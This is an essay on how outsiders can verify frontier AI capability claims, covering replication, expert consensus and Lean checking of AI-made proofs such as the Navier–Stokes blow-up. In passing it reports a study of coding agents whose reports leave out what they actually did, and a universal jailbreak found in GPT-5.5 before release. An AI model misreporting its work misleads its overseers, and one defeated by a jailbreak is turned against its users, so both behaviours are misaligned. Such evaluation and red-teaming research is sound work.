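# Independent replication and expert consensus on frontier AI capability claims

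## What do developers claim, and what would count as confirmation?

A capability claim is a statement that a named AI system can do a given task under stated conditions. Most of the claims that attract attention come from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train frontier models (models at or near the best performance available at the time). Developers make these claims in launch announcements, research papers and system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model. Governments, customers and investors act on the claims, but few can test a model themselves, so they rely on the developer's word, on a handful of outsiders who have investigated the claim, or on the general opinion of experts in the field.

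The kind of claim a developer makes determines what a check can establish. Some claims concern an output, such as a proof or a program. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, relays Axios reporting that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the help of a research version of Anthropic's model Claude. Other claims concern a test score. Google announced its model Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 with the top place on a new index of test results, and the commentator thezvi complained in *AI #192* that the public could not yet use the model.

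A third sort of claim is about an effect in the world, for example that the model helps a novice do something dangerous or successfully attacks a computer network. This includes denials of such effects. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statement that external testers found no "uplift" above a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Uplift means the help a model adds to what people could already do. Finally, a developer may claim something about its own operations. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called the model its first to be "instrumental in creating itself", as Transformer's *Going in blind* reported. The evidence for such a claim is in the company's logs and its staff's memories.

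### Four ways to come to believe a claim

An output check establishes that a result credited to a model is correct, and it doesn't require running the model. For example, mathematicians can check a proof by reading it or by writing it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. A re-run repeats the developer's own test with the same materials and settings. A replication is a fresh test of the same claim by people the developer does not employ. Expert consensus is agreement across a wide body of qualified people, most of whom have not tested the claim themselves.

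The distinction between a re-run and a replication resembles one that the Association for Computing Machinery draws for computational research. Under its definitions, a result is reproducible if an independent group can get it with the original author's materials, and replicable if the group can get it with materials it has developed entirely by itself. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) adopts these definitions, but its attempts to repeat studies that had used commercial language models fitted neither, because the models had since changed and the original materials were incomplete.

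People sometimes mistake recalculating a result from stored data for a re-run, but it confirms less. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of the gap between what programming agents do and what they report, includes a script that recalculates one of its main figures, 0.406582, from 4,799 stored judgments. Running the script checks the arithmetic, but the paper states that this reproduces recorded evaluations and is not an independent re-run of the measurement.

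In a hypothetical case, a company called Larkfield announces that its new model has proved a conjecture in combinatorics on its own, and that the model solves 60% of research problems of similar difficulty, based on 30 of the 50 problems on Larkfield's private list. Mathematicians write the proof in Lean and the computer accepts it. This confirms that the conjecture is a theorem, but it doesn't test whether the model worked on its own, because the Lean file doesn't show who chose the key lemma, how many failed attempts Larkfield's staff threw away, or whether somebody nudged the model towards the right method on the third try.

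Larkfield then lends an outside team its 50 problems and its harness, the software around a model in a test (its tools, memory, prompts and limits). The team counts 29 correct solutions, so the re-run succeeds. A second group writes 50 new problems, asks specialists to match them for difficulty, and builds its own harness. The model solves 11. A drop from 30 to 11 is too large to be chance, but it has several possible explanations. Larkfield's problems may have resembled material in the model's training data. The new problems may be harder than the specialists thought. The second group may also have done too little elicitation, the effort spent on getting a model to show its best performance. A poll of 300 combinatorialists might well find that most of them believe the 60% figure, because they have heard that the proof is correct.

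That last inference is poor but very easy to make. The proof was the part of the announcement that others could check, and it made the rest seem credible too. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the test to the claim. Larkfield tested 50 problems that it chose itself, so generalizing to "research problems of similar difficulty" requires an argument about how it chose them.

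### Confirming an assessment and testing the claim another way

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, drew a related distinction in August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) separates confirmation from robustness. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine the developer's own work and ask whether its conclusions have good support. They may re-run selected tests, review the design of the tests on paper, or trace the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. In a robustness assessment, outsiders pick their own methods. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures how well models carry out long tasks unaided, brings its own tasks and scoring criteria; other testers try to break a model's safeguards as an attacker would. (The Forum also lists a function called supplementation, in which outsiders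 lend the developer expertise and are not mainly there to examine its claims.)

The Forum calls a re-run "replication testing", which can be confusing because the assessor follows the developer's method throughout. Re-runs are still useful. The Forum says they often reveal errors in how the developer ran the original test, hidden biases in the scoring, or results that swing with small changes in the prompt. It suggests one when, for example, a model falls narrowly below a danger threshold for autonomous AI research. But a re-run can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. If a quiz meant to detect skill at building biological weapons actually measures knowledge of textbook microbiology, re-running it correctly will produce the same misleading score, so someone has to question the design or use a different test.

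When outsiders use a different test and disagree with the developer, they face the Larkfield problem, because either the claim or their method may be at fault. The Forum concedes that the quality of outside methods varies and that few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a subject. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff at the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, wrote that they had a long way to go before they could claim to get nearly as much from a model as a well-motivated user could.

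If a developer claims that its model can do something, an outside group's failure to get the same performance is weak evidence against the claim, at least until the group shows that it tried as hard as the developer did. If the developer claims that its model cannot do something, one well-documented success by outsiders is enough to refute the claim, while repeated failures only make it more likely to be true.

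The Forum's report describes its members' practices in safety assessments and expressly excludes general performance testing, so it is not evidence that developers submit their ordinary capability claims to either kind of scrutiny. The distinction between the two kinds still applies to those claims.

### What outsiders have to work with

Sometimes outsiders have only the published output, which is enough for an output check but very little else. For example, Exame reported that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library said they had formally verified the Riemann proof, but the proof does not let readers test the research model on a new problem.

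The public product allows more, because anyone with an account can test it. But its safeguards may block the task a tester wants to try, and it may change while keeping its name. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) points out that several papers report results for "gpt-4o" without saying when the researchers ran it, although the model under that name nine months ago was, strictly, different from last month's. Developers also add web search, longer memory or links to other software after a release, and the AI Security Institute counts such additions among the reasons to test again.

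Pre-release access lets a chosen evaluator test a model before the public can use it, but the time is short. The AI Security Institute estimated that a light round of automated tests, including quality checks and reporting, would take one to two weeks. The deepest assessments, which can include studies of how much a model helps human volunteers, would take several weeks. The tested model may also differ from the one on sale, sometimes deliberately, because evaluators may ask for a version with fewer safeguards to see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some filters for each other when they tested one another's models in 2025, and both stressed that the results did not accurately reflect behaviour in commercial products, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

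It can also happen because the developer keeps working until launch day. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the AI Security Institute took six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model past its refusals across the board. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test whether the final configuration worked. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own testing of the released version.

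Even an evaluator with plenty of time has trouble proving that the model it tested is the one customers get. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed this as unsolved and sketched a remedy. Secure hardware would issue a certificate for the exact system the evaluator tested, and a public registry would hold the certificate so that customers could compare it with the system they are using.

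Internal records are the least available kind of evidence, and the only kind that can confirm claims about a developer's operations. When Anthropic had to judge in February 2026 whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, its usual tests were no longer conclusive, so it surveyed 16 employees. The company concluded that the model probably could not, but said it remained uncertain. To check that judgment, an outsider would need the survey questions, the answers, and an account of how Anthropic chose the 16 employees. Even then, a document may describe how a test was supposed to run but not how it actually ran. Several proposals would give outsiders graded access to such records.

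Outside researchers may lose whatever access they have to a model. Developers retire old models, partly because running them takes computing capacity that newer models could use. They also hold some models back. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its own safety criteria, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November 2026 that some of their unreleased models might never reach the public. Once a model is no longer available, mathematicians can still check its proofs, but nobody outside the company can re-run its tests.

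### How much can a reader check from the documents alone?

Most people lack this access and must judge a claim by what the developer published with it. In *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Chaudhury tried to measure how often that is enough. He took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and used his own six-field rubric to score whether a reader could reproduce each claim from the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable.

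Three faults accounted for most of the failures. Some claims were worded so ambiguously that a reader could not tell what result would prove them wrong; "excels at coding" would be one example. In other cases, the developer had not fully specified the test protocol. A score means little if nobody knows how many attempts the model had or which tools it could use, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a checklist that also covers code, scripts, software dependencies and the random seeds that fix chance elements in a run. The third fault was a lack of access to the context of the evaluation. Canada's industry ministry, ISED, explains in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that readers need this context to judge how broadly a result applies.

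Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the 21% should be treated with caution. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample of everything these companies publish, the true share could plausibly be from about 13% to 33%, and claims from the same document probably share the same gaps, which widens the range. The threshold for "verifiable" also depends on one person's rubric. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* faced the same difficulty and says a representative audit would need 50 to 100 papers and a second auditor to check whether two people score the same material alike.

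A larger audit produced a somewhat higher figure. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (short descriptions that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face) and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford testing project. He found 38.1% well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated, and the rest in between. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two audits' percentages are not comparable because the documents and scales differ, but in both audits most claims lacked full support in the public record.

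Claims that nobody can verify from a public document may still be true, and an evaluator with pre-release access may be able to confirm them. Verifiable claims still need to be checked, because a developer can describe its test in full and get the number wrong.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the claims with the gravest consequences are the hardest to reproduce. They judge, without a formal count, that developers often release the questions behind an ordinary benchmark score but tend to summarize tests for weapons uplift in prose, with no protocol. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published their own evaluations, which is about as much openness as any developer has offered. But key sections of the risk assessment remained redacted, and the capability evaluations relied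 largely on Anthropic's internal methods.

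## Why do small groups settle technical disputes, and when should others believe them?

Few people can test a disputed technical claim, because they need the equipment, the skill to use it, and enough interest in somebody else's result to spend months on it. The sociologist Harry Collins called the few scientists directly engaged in testing such a claim the "core set". Everyone else, including most scientists in the same field, waits for their conclusions. Collins set out the idea in a 1981 paper, *The Place of the "Core Set" in Modern Science*. Members of a core set follow the accepted methods of their field, but Collins thought that methods alone don't always decide the outcome, and that it also matters who argues hardest and who gives way.

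Collins's main example is a dispute over gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. In *Gravity's Ghost* (2011), he recalls driving 5,000 miles as a doctoral student in 1972 to interview scientists about gravitational waves and three other topics while the dispute was still going on.

### Weber's waves and the experimenter's regress

The physicist Joseph Weber built the first working detector, an aluminium bar meant to vibrate when a gravitational wave passed. To rule out local disturbances, he looked for signals that appeared in two widely separated bars at once, and around 1970 he reported finding them. According to *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010), Weber's detection rate was about 1,000 times what physicists expected from general relativity. Other groups still found his results credible enough to build their own detectors.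 Six experiments looked for the waves and found nothing.

Six failures against one success didn't settle the dispute, because the six groups might have built poor detectors. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, explains why this is hard to rule out. Experimenting depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people can't fully write down, so the only reliable way to tell whether somebody has done an experiment properly is to see whether it gives the right result. Here the right result was itself in dispute. To judge whether Weber or the six groups had done bad work, physicists needed to know whether waves of that strength were reaching the Earth, and to find that out they needed a good detector. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress.

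The regress is easy to overstate. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins claims only that replications alone cannot end an argument while somebody is willing to keep blaming the apparatus. He denies having argued that replication is impossible or that Weber's critics behaved irrationally.

Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, describes the negative results as essentially ambivalent, because each experimenter could have said either that there were no gravitational waves or that he lacked the skill to find them. The physicist Richard Garwin was the first to publish a flat rejection of Weber's claim, which seems to have encouraged others to do the same. Collins thinks the negative results needed this help from certain scientists, who worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. By about 1975 almost nobody outside Weber's circle believed him, though he still hadn't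 changed his mind when he died in 2000.

### Does calibration break the circle?

Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes on the philosophy of experiment, thinks that the evidence did far more to settle the dispute. In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), he summarizes Collins's circle, in which a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus gives, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. His way out is calibration. The experimenter feeds the apparatus a substitute signal of known size and checks whether it registers. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber could not detect such pulses with his own method of analysis, and neither could his critics when they tried his method. These tests gave evidence about whose set-up worked without anyone having to know whether gravitational waves existed.

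Franklin lists more evidence against Weber's results. The critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They ran their own data through Weber's preferred method and still found nothing. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences between his detectors, and he had also reported coincidences between two sets of data recorded four hours apart. He suggested that a wave might release energy already stored in the metal, which would make the bars more sensitive than theory allowed. Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this for two months by injecting pulses too weak to detect, and none became detectable.

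Collins answers that calibration assumes an artificial pulse affects a bar in the same way as a gravitational wave would, and that Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept that. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin and Slobodan Perovic reply that the case is not at all typical. They argue that the substitute signal is clearly adequate in most experiments, and that where there is doubt, physicists work hard to remove it.

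Franklin seems to be right that physicists had good reasons by 1975 to reject Weber's claim. A defender can always reject the substitute signal, but he then needs a new hypothesis about how the real one differs, and his critics may be able to test that too, as Drever did. Whether a program contains an error also doesn't depend on what one believes about gravity. Collins better explains how the verdict spread and then became settled. In 1976 Weber published a detailed defence with evidence against one of the main charges, that his signal depended on where he set the detection threshold. Franklin found that nobody tried to answer this defence. Other papers had cited Weber's 1970 paper 149 times, but the 1976 paper had only 14 citations, three of them from Weber himself. So when a dispute ends, outsiders can't assume that somebody has answered every objection.

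Some disputes avoid the regress. Collins also studied a scientist called Harrison who had great difficulty building two lasers of a known type, despite his experience and his good contacts with experts. But everyone agreed that a working laser should vaporize concrete, so there was never any doubt about whether Harrison had succeeded. The regress also becomes less of a problem once a field accepts that a phenomenon is real. When much larger detectors registered a signal on 14 September 2015, Collins at first took it for another false alarm, but within three days he believed it. He expects that physicists can now judge a gravitational-wave experiment by its outcome.

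Capability claims come in both kinds. When a computer accepts a proof in Lean, mathematicians have evidence nearly as hard to dispute as vaporized concrete. An outside group that gets a lower test score than the developer is in a position closer to that of Weber's critics. As a rough counterpart to calibration, the team that wrote new problems for Larkfield's model could first run its harness on an older model whose ability nobody disputes. If the older model gets the expected score, Larkfield will find it harder to say that the team doesn't know how to run a test. Larkfield could still reply that the new model needs different handling, which is the same objection Collins raised about the artificial pulse.

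### What can a layperson go on?

Members of a core set can argue about the substance of a dispute, but most other people have to decide which expert to believe without being able to judge the subject themselves. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can ever make that choice with good reason, and lists five kinds of evidence that might help.

The first kind of evidence is the arguments the experts give. A novice usually can't assess the premises, but may notice that one expert offers a rebuttal to every point and the other offers none. Goldman counts this as an indirect sign of greater expertise, but warns that a practised debater can look well informed without being so.

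Two further kinds of evidence come from other experts. A novice can look at how many of them agree with each side and how third parties rate the two rivals, including through degrees and professional credentials. Both kinds of evidence depend on the other experts having formed their opinions independently.

The fourth is evidence of interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias could explain the gap, but companies may also mostly pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. Even so, a gap that large is a reason to ask who paid for a study. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for a novice to spot, because there is no unbiased rival expert to compare with. For example, researchers competing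 for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders.

Goldman thinks that the fifth, a track record, may be the best. Checking one often takes no expertise, because many questions that only an expert can answer today will be easy for anyone to answer later. For example, anyone in the right place on the day can see whether an expert predicted an eclipse correctly. A group that tests a model before its release can build up a record in the same way, if users later find that the model does what the group said it would. However, novices can seldom get such records when they need them.

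### Why counting heads misleads

The number of experts on each side is often the easiest of these things to find out, but it can mislead, and Goldman spends much of his paper explaining why. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion, however many of them there are and even if he is usually right.

Even partial copying can make a second expert's agreement uninformative. Suppose she agrees with the first expert 80% of the time, whether he is right or wrong. A novice who hears that they agree learns nothing more about whether he is right. Goldman calls the second expert a non-discriminating reflector of the first. Her agreement counts as evidence only if she is more likely to agree when he is right, for instance because she has run her own experiment, or because she has checked his reasons for mistakes and would have objected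 if she had found any.

When experts give numerical estimates, a formula measures the loss. Take n experts who are equally accurate, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them: 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. If one expert's error has variance v, the average of all n estimates has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m fully independent experts would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts, which is how many fully independent judgments the group is worth:

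m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | 1,000 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

However large the group, its effective number can't exceed 1 / r. At a correlation of 0.5 that limit is 2, so three people who worked independently are worth more than a group of any size with that correlation. This reasoning goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which also works out more general cases.

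Research mentioned in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, found an average correlation (r) of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. The figure for AI researchers may be higher or lower. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* notes that agreement between judges differs considerably from one field to another, so any value for a dispute about a model is a guess. There is reason to fear that r is high. Sandman (2017), a risk communication consultant, observes that most expert opinions are second-hand, because experts who haven't read the key studies repeat what other experts say about them. If the 300 combinatorialists in the Larkfield example have all read the same announcement, their errors will be nearly identical.

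The formula concerns errors and shouldn't be applied to agreement itself. Experts who agree because each independently reached the right answer don't have correlated errors, but an outsider who sees only the agreement can't tell whether they agree for that reason. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared experts' forecasts with outcomes and found that agreement among the experts did not predict a panel's performance.

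### When does a consensus indicate knowledge?

One objection to valuing independence so highly is that experts who talk to each other correct each other's mistakes, which is why institutions bring them together to write joint statements. The philosopher Boaz Miller makes this objection to Goldman in his 2013 paper *When is consensus knowledge based?*. Goldman can partly answer it, since he gives credit to someone who critically examines another expert's reasons, but discussion does make experts' errors more alike.

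The formula compares groups whose members are equally accurate, but discussion may change their accuracy. If ten independent experts talk until the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5, their effective number falls from 10 to 1.8. Their average will still be as accurate as before if the typical size of each person's error has shrunk by a little more than half. If they pool everything they know and agree on one estimate, their effective number is 1, but the estimate may be excellent. A low effective number is therefore a reason to give little weight to the number of members, but it doesn't show that the group is wrong.

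Miller therefore asks when knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus, since experts can also agree by luck, because they share a bias, or because agreeing suits them. He mentions a 1956 report on radiation by leading American geneticists, which hid major disagreements over safe doses. One motive was to stop physicists from claiming the subject. Miller proposes three conditions, each of which a consensus can meet to varying degrees.

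The first condition, social calibration, is that the parties mean the same thing and use the same standards of evidence. If some mathematicians take "the model proved it on its own" to allow hints from staff and others don't, they agree only on the wording. The second condition, apparent consilience of evidence, is that the consensus rests on varied lines of evidence that all seem to support the same conclusion, and that the group has not ignored or suppressed contrary evidence. For a capability claim, the lines of evidence might be a re-run, a replication and the experience of users.

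The last condition is social diversity, and Miller defends it with a thought experiment. Suppose every scientist agrees that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and several different types of studies back this up. Then it turns out tobacco companies had supported all the studies. The studies haven't changed, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation for the agreement. Miller concludes that varied evidence is not enough if all of it depends on people with the same interest. Social diversity is the hardest condition to meet when most people able to test a model work for its developer or a competitor.

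Even a varied group can agree on something false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when the cause was usually a bacterium. Miller attributes this mistake to several unrelated causes. A prominent scientist had published what looked like a refutation of the bacterial theory, physiologists thought that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies had little reason to replace a lifetime of antacids with one course of antibiotics. Miller's conditions make a consensus more likely to reflect knowledge, but he does not claim that they guarantee it.

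### One insider and one outsider

An example with invented numbers shows how much an endorser's interest in a claim can matter. Larkfield says that its model can solve research problems in combinatorics without help, and a reader who has heard nothing else gives the claim a 30% chance of being true. Then a Larkfield researcher endorses it. People in her position endorse 95% of true claims of this kind but also 60% of false ones, because they share the company's hopes and would rather not contradict it.

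If 300 of 1,000 such claims are true, the insider endorses 285 of the true claims and 420 of the 700 false ones. Only 285 of her 705 endorsements are correct, so her endorsement raises the reader's belief in a claim from 30% to about 40%. An outsider who endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones would endorse 270 true claims and 70 false ones, so his endorsement raises that belief to about 79%. He misses more true claims than she does, but his endorsement is much stronger evidence because he endorses far fewer false ones.

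If five Larkfield insiders made their mistakes independently, their joint endorsement would raise the belief to about 81%, slightly more than the one outsider's would. If all five relied on the same internal briefing, the belief would stay at 40%.

The example may seem unfair to the insider, who has probably seen logs and failed runs that no outsider will see. But better evidence helps the reader only if it changes what the insider says. An insider who could always tell true claims from false ones, but still endorsed 60% of the false ones out of loyalty, would raise the reader's belief in a claim to just 42%. If her evidence led her to endorse 95% of true claims and only 5% of false ones, her endorsement would raise it to 89%, and she would be a better witness than the outsider. At that 95% rate for true claims, she overtakes the outsider once she endorses fewer than about one false claim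 in ten. Where an insider works is therefore not reason enough alone to dismiss her, because the value of her endorsement depends on how often she would have given it if the claim had been false.

Now suppose the original insider says the claim is wrong. She rejects only 5% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so her rejection lowers the reader's belief from 30% to about 5%. The outsider's rejection lowers it to almost the same figure. Because she is reluctant to contradict her employer, her objection is almost as informative as his, even though her endorsement was nearly worthless. Sandman similarly advises anyone looking for an expert whom sceptics will believe to choose one who leans the other way.

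This calculation assumes that the insider has to say yes or no. Employees can also keep quiet, and a reader can't easily tell whether their silence comes from doubt, a confidentiality agreement or lack of interest. Nor can a reader always tell which answer goes against the employer's interest. For example, an employee's warning that a model is very good at breaking into computers could embarrass the company or advertise its product.

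## How were AI-produced mathematical proofs checked?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, called this a misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom had listed the problems as "open" only because he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

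Bloom could easily refute the claim because he knew what his list meant and the solutions had already been published. The main claims of 2026 concerned new proofs, some of which were too long for any person to read. Mathematicians checked them with Lean, which is extremely reliable at verifying that a formal proof is logically valid. People still have to check the rest, including whether the formal statement matches the original problem.

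### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Journal articles skip steps that expert readers can fill in, and readers sometimes miss a gap that nobody can fill. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the resulting "trust bottleneck", in which mathematicians build on one another's results but can't personally verify them all. Lean allows no gaps. A mathematician or a model states the theorem in Lean's language, where every term has an exact definition, and then supplies the proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. Most of the other software only helps people write proofs, so a mistake there should do no harm as long as the kernel works. In *Lean* (2026), de Moura, Lean's chief architect, adds that users can export a finished proof and check it with separate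 programs.

People still need to check several things. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for anyone who claims a proof, the files must compile (Lean must process them without errors) on other people's computers, and the compiled files must include the one with the main theorem. The proof must also use only Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions that mathematicians using Lean normally accept. This matters because a user can add any axiom, including a false one, or write the word "sorry" to skip a step. A built-in command lists the axioms behind a theorem, so both are easy to detect.

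A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why it is worth reading the list of axioms a proof uses. The theorem is true, but this proof, short enough to fit on a screen, was invalid. The security company Trail of Bits explains how it worked in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean can evaluate an expression by its logical definition or, much faster, by running compiled code. For one function that cuts a piece out of a text, the two methods gave different answers when the requested position was extremely large. The definition returned nothing, while the compiled code returned the whole text. The proof combined these results to derive that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, and the axiom command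 revealed it. Lean's developers closed the issue in five days. Trail of Bits still wants more independent checkers, since a fault in a single program could let a false proof through.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the intended problem. A user can write a complicated statement unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. A user can even redefine the whole numbers so that a statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else. For a few famous problems, Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already has a statement that its maintainers have checked. For anything else, an expert in Lean has to compare the formal statement with the claim. Lean also has no access to the paper that accompanies the code, so it can't check whether the two contain the same argument.

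The length of a proof is much less of an obstacle. In 2026 dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a rival effort with a five-year grant, compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool. One outsider could therefore confirm the result without reading more than a tiny part of the proof.

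### Navier–Stokes: a theorem and a quarrel

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years mathematicians had wondered whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must continue to do so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which is called blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute included the question among its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. The official description contains four statements, and a proof of any one is enough. Statements C and D say that blow-up can happen, and both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

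On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a blow-up of this forced kind. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 AI agents had found it, running on an unreleased model and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents worked for about 88 hours, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. A hundred of them began with the Euler equations, a simpler version for fluids without internal friction, and found a blow-up after about 50 hours. This convinced OpenAI that the harder problem was within reach. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models produce. OpenAI said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, according to the company's account in Point.md's report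 on the medallists' letter.

OpenAI published a paper of more than 120 pages together with the Lean code. The code gave mathematicians good reason to believe the theorem, but it is not evidence for OpenAI's own figures about agents, hours and messages. An outsider would need the unreleased model and, by OpenAI's estimate, $15 million to repeat the search.

Another team had announced related results a few hours earlier. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in his own time, had used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to prove blow-up with a smooth outside force for the Euler equations, among others. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) reported that they had these results on 15 August and a Lean check on 22 August. Buckmaster called the machine-written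 proof the most horrendous he had seen, and the two were still rewriting it when they decided to publish. Terence Tao (2026), a Fields medallist at UCLA, called the work a remarkable achievement after Buckmaster explained the main ideas to him over the phone. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that Buckmaster and Alpöge held back a fourth result, about a modified form of Navier–Stokes, because its Lean check was unfinished.

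The two efforts were connected. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports OpenAI's account that it started work on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. OpenAI later traced the rumour to Alpöge and Buckmaster. On 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to explain that Anthropic was not behind his project. Three days later OpenAI told him that it had a forced blow-up for Navier–Stokes.

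Buckmaster found this alarming because OpenAI had followed the same broad approach as his team, which "almost nobody" else was working on. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, he says that Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, offered to let him write the paper announcing the full result, but without Alpöge as a co-author. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and said he had followed academic norms, according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI's model had seen the drafts that he and Alpöge kept in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI said it had not accessed their user data while working on the proof. Buckmaster says that he got no clear answer about training, but that he isn't accusing OpenAI of using the drafts.

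As with Larkfield's proof, Lean can't help resolve this part of the dispute. The claim that a model found a proof is stronger if the model also found the approach. Evidence of where the approach came from would have to be in OpenAI's instructions to the agents, its logs and its training data. Without these records, outsiders have two conflicting accounts from people with a great deal at stake. They can't tell whether the shared approach came from a leak, from the model, or from the published work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that Buckmaster and Alpöge had built on.

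Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint declaration, which Tao announced on Mastodon. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes their view that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". They complained that companies treat famous problems as trophies, while mathematicians use them to develop understanding. OpenAI's proof could be correct even if the medallists are right, so their agreement shouldn't count for or against the capability claim. Tao's separate criticism, that developers rarely disclose the approaches their models tried without success, does bear on that claim. A model that solves one famous problem out of two attempts is much more capable than one that solves one out of two hundred, and readers of the announcement couldn't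 tell which described OpenAI's model.

OpenAI also approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. They are unpaid, publish their recommendations and have no power over any company's decisions. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing a large number of further results, and in October the company published 706 of them together.

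### Does the code prove what the paper says?

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code are separate documents, and a model translated one into the other. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) argues that the translation is unfaithful and that checking the code in Lean therefore guarantees nothing about the paper.

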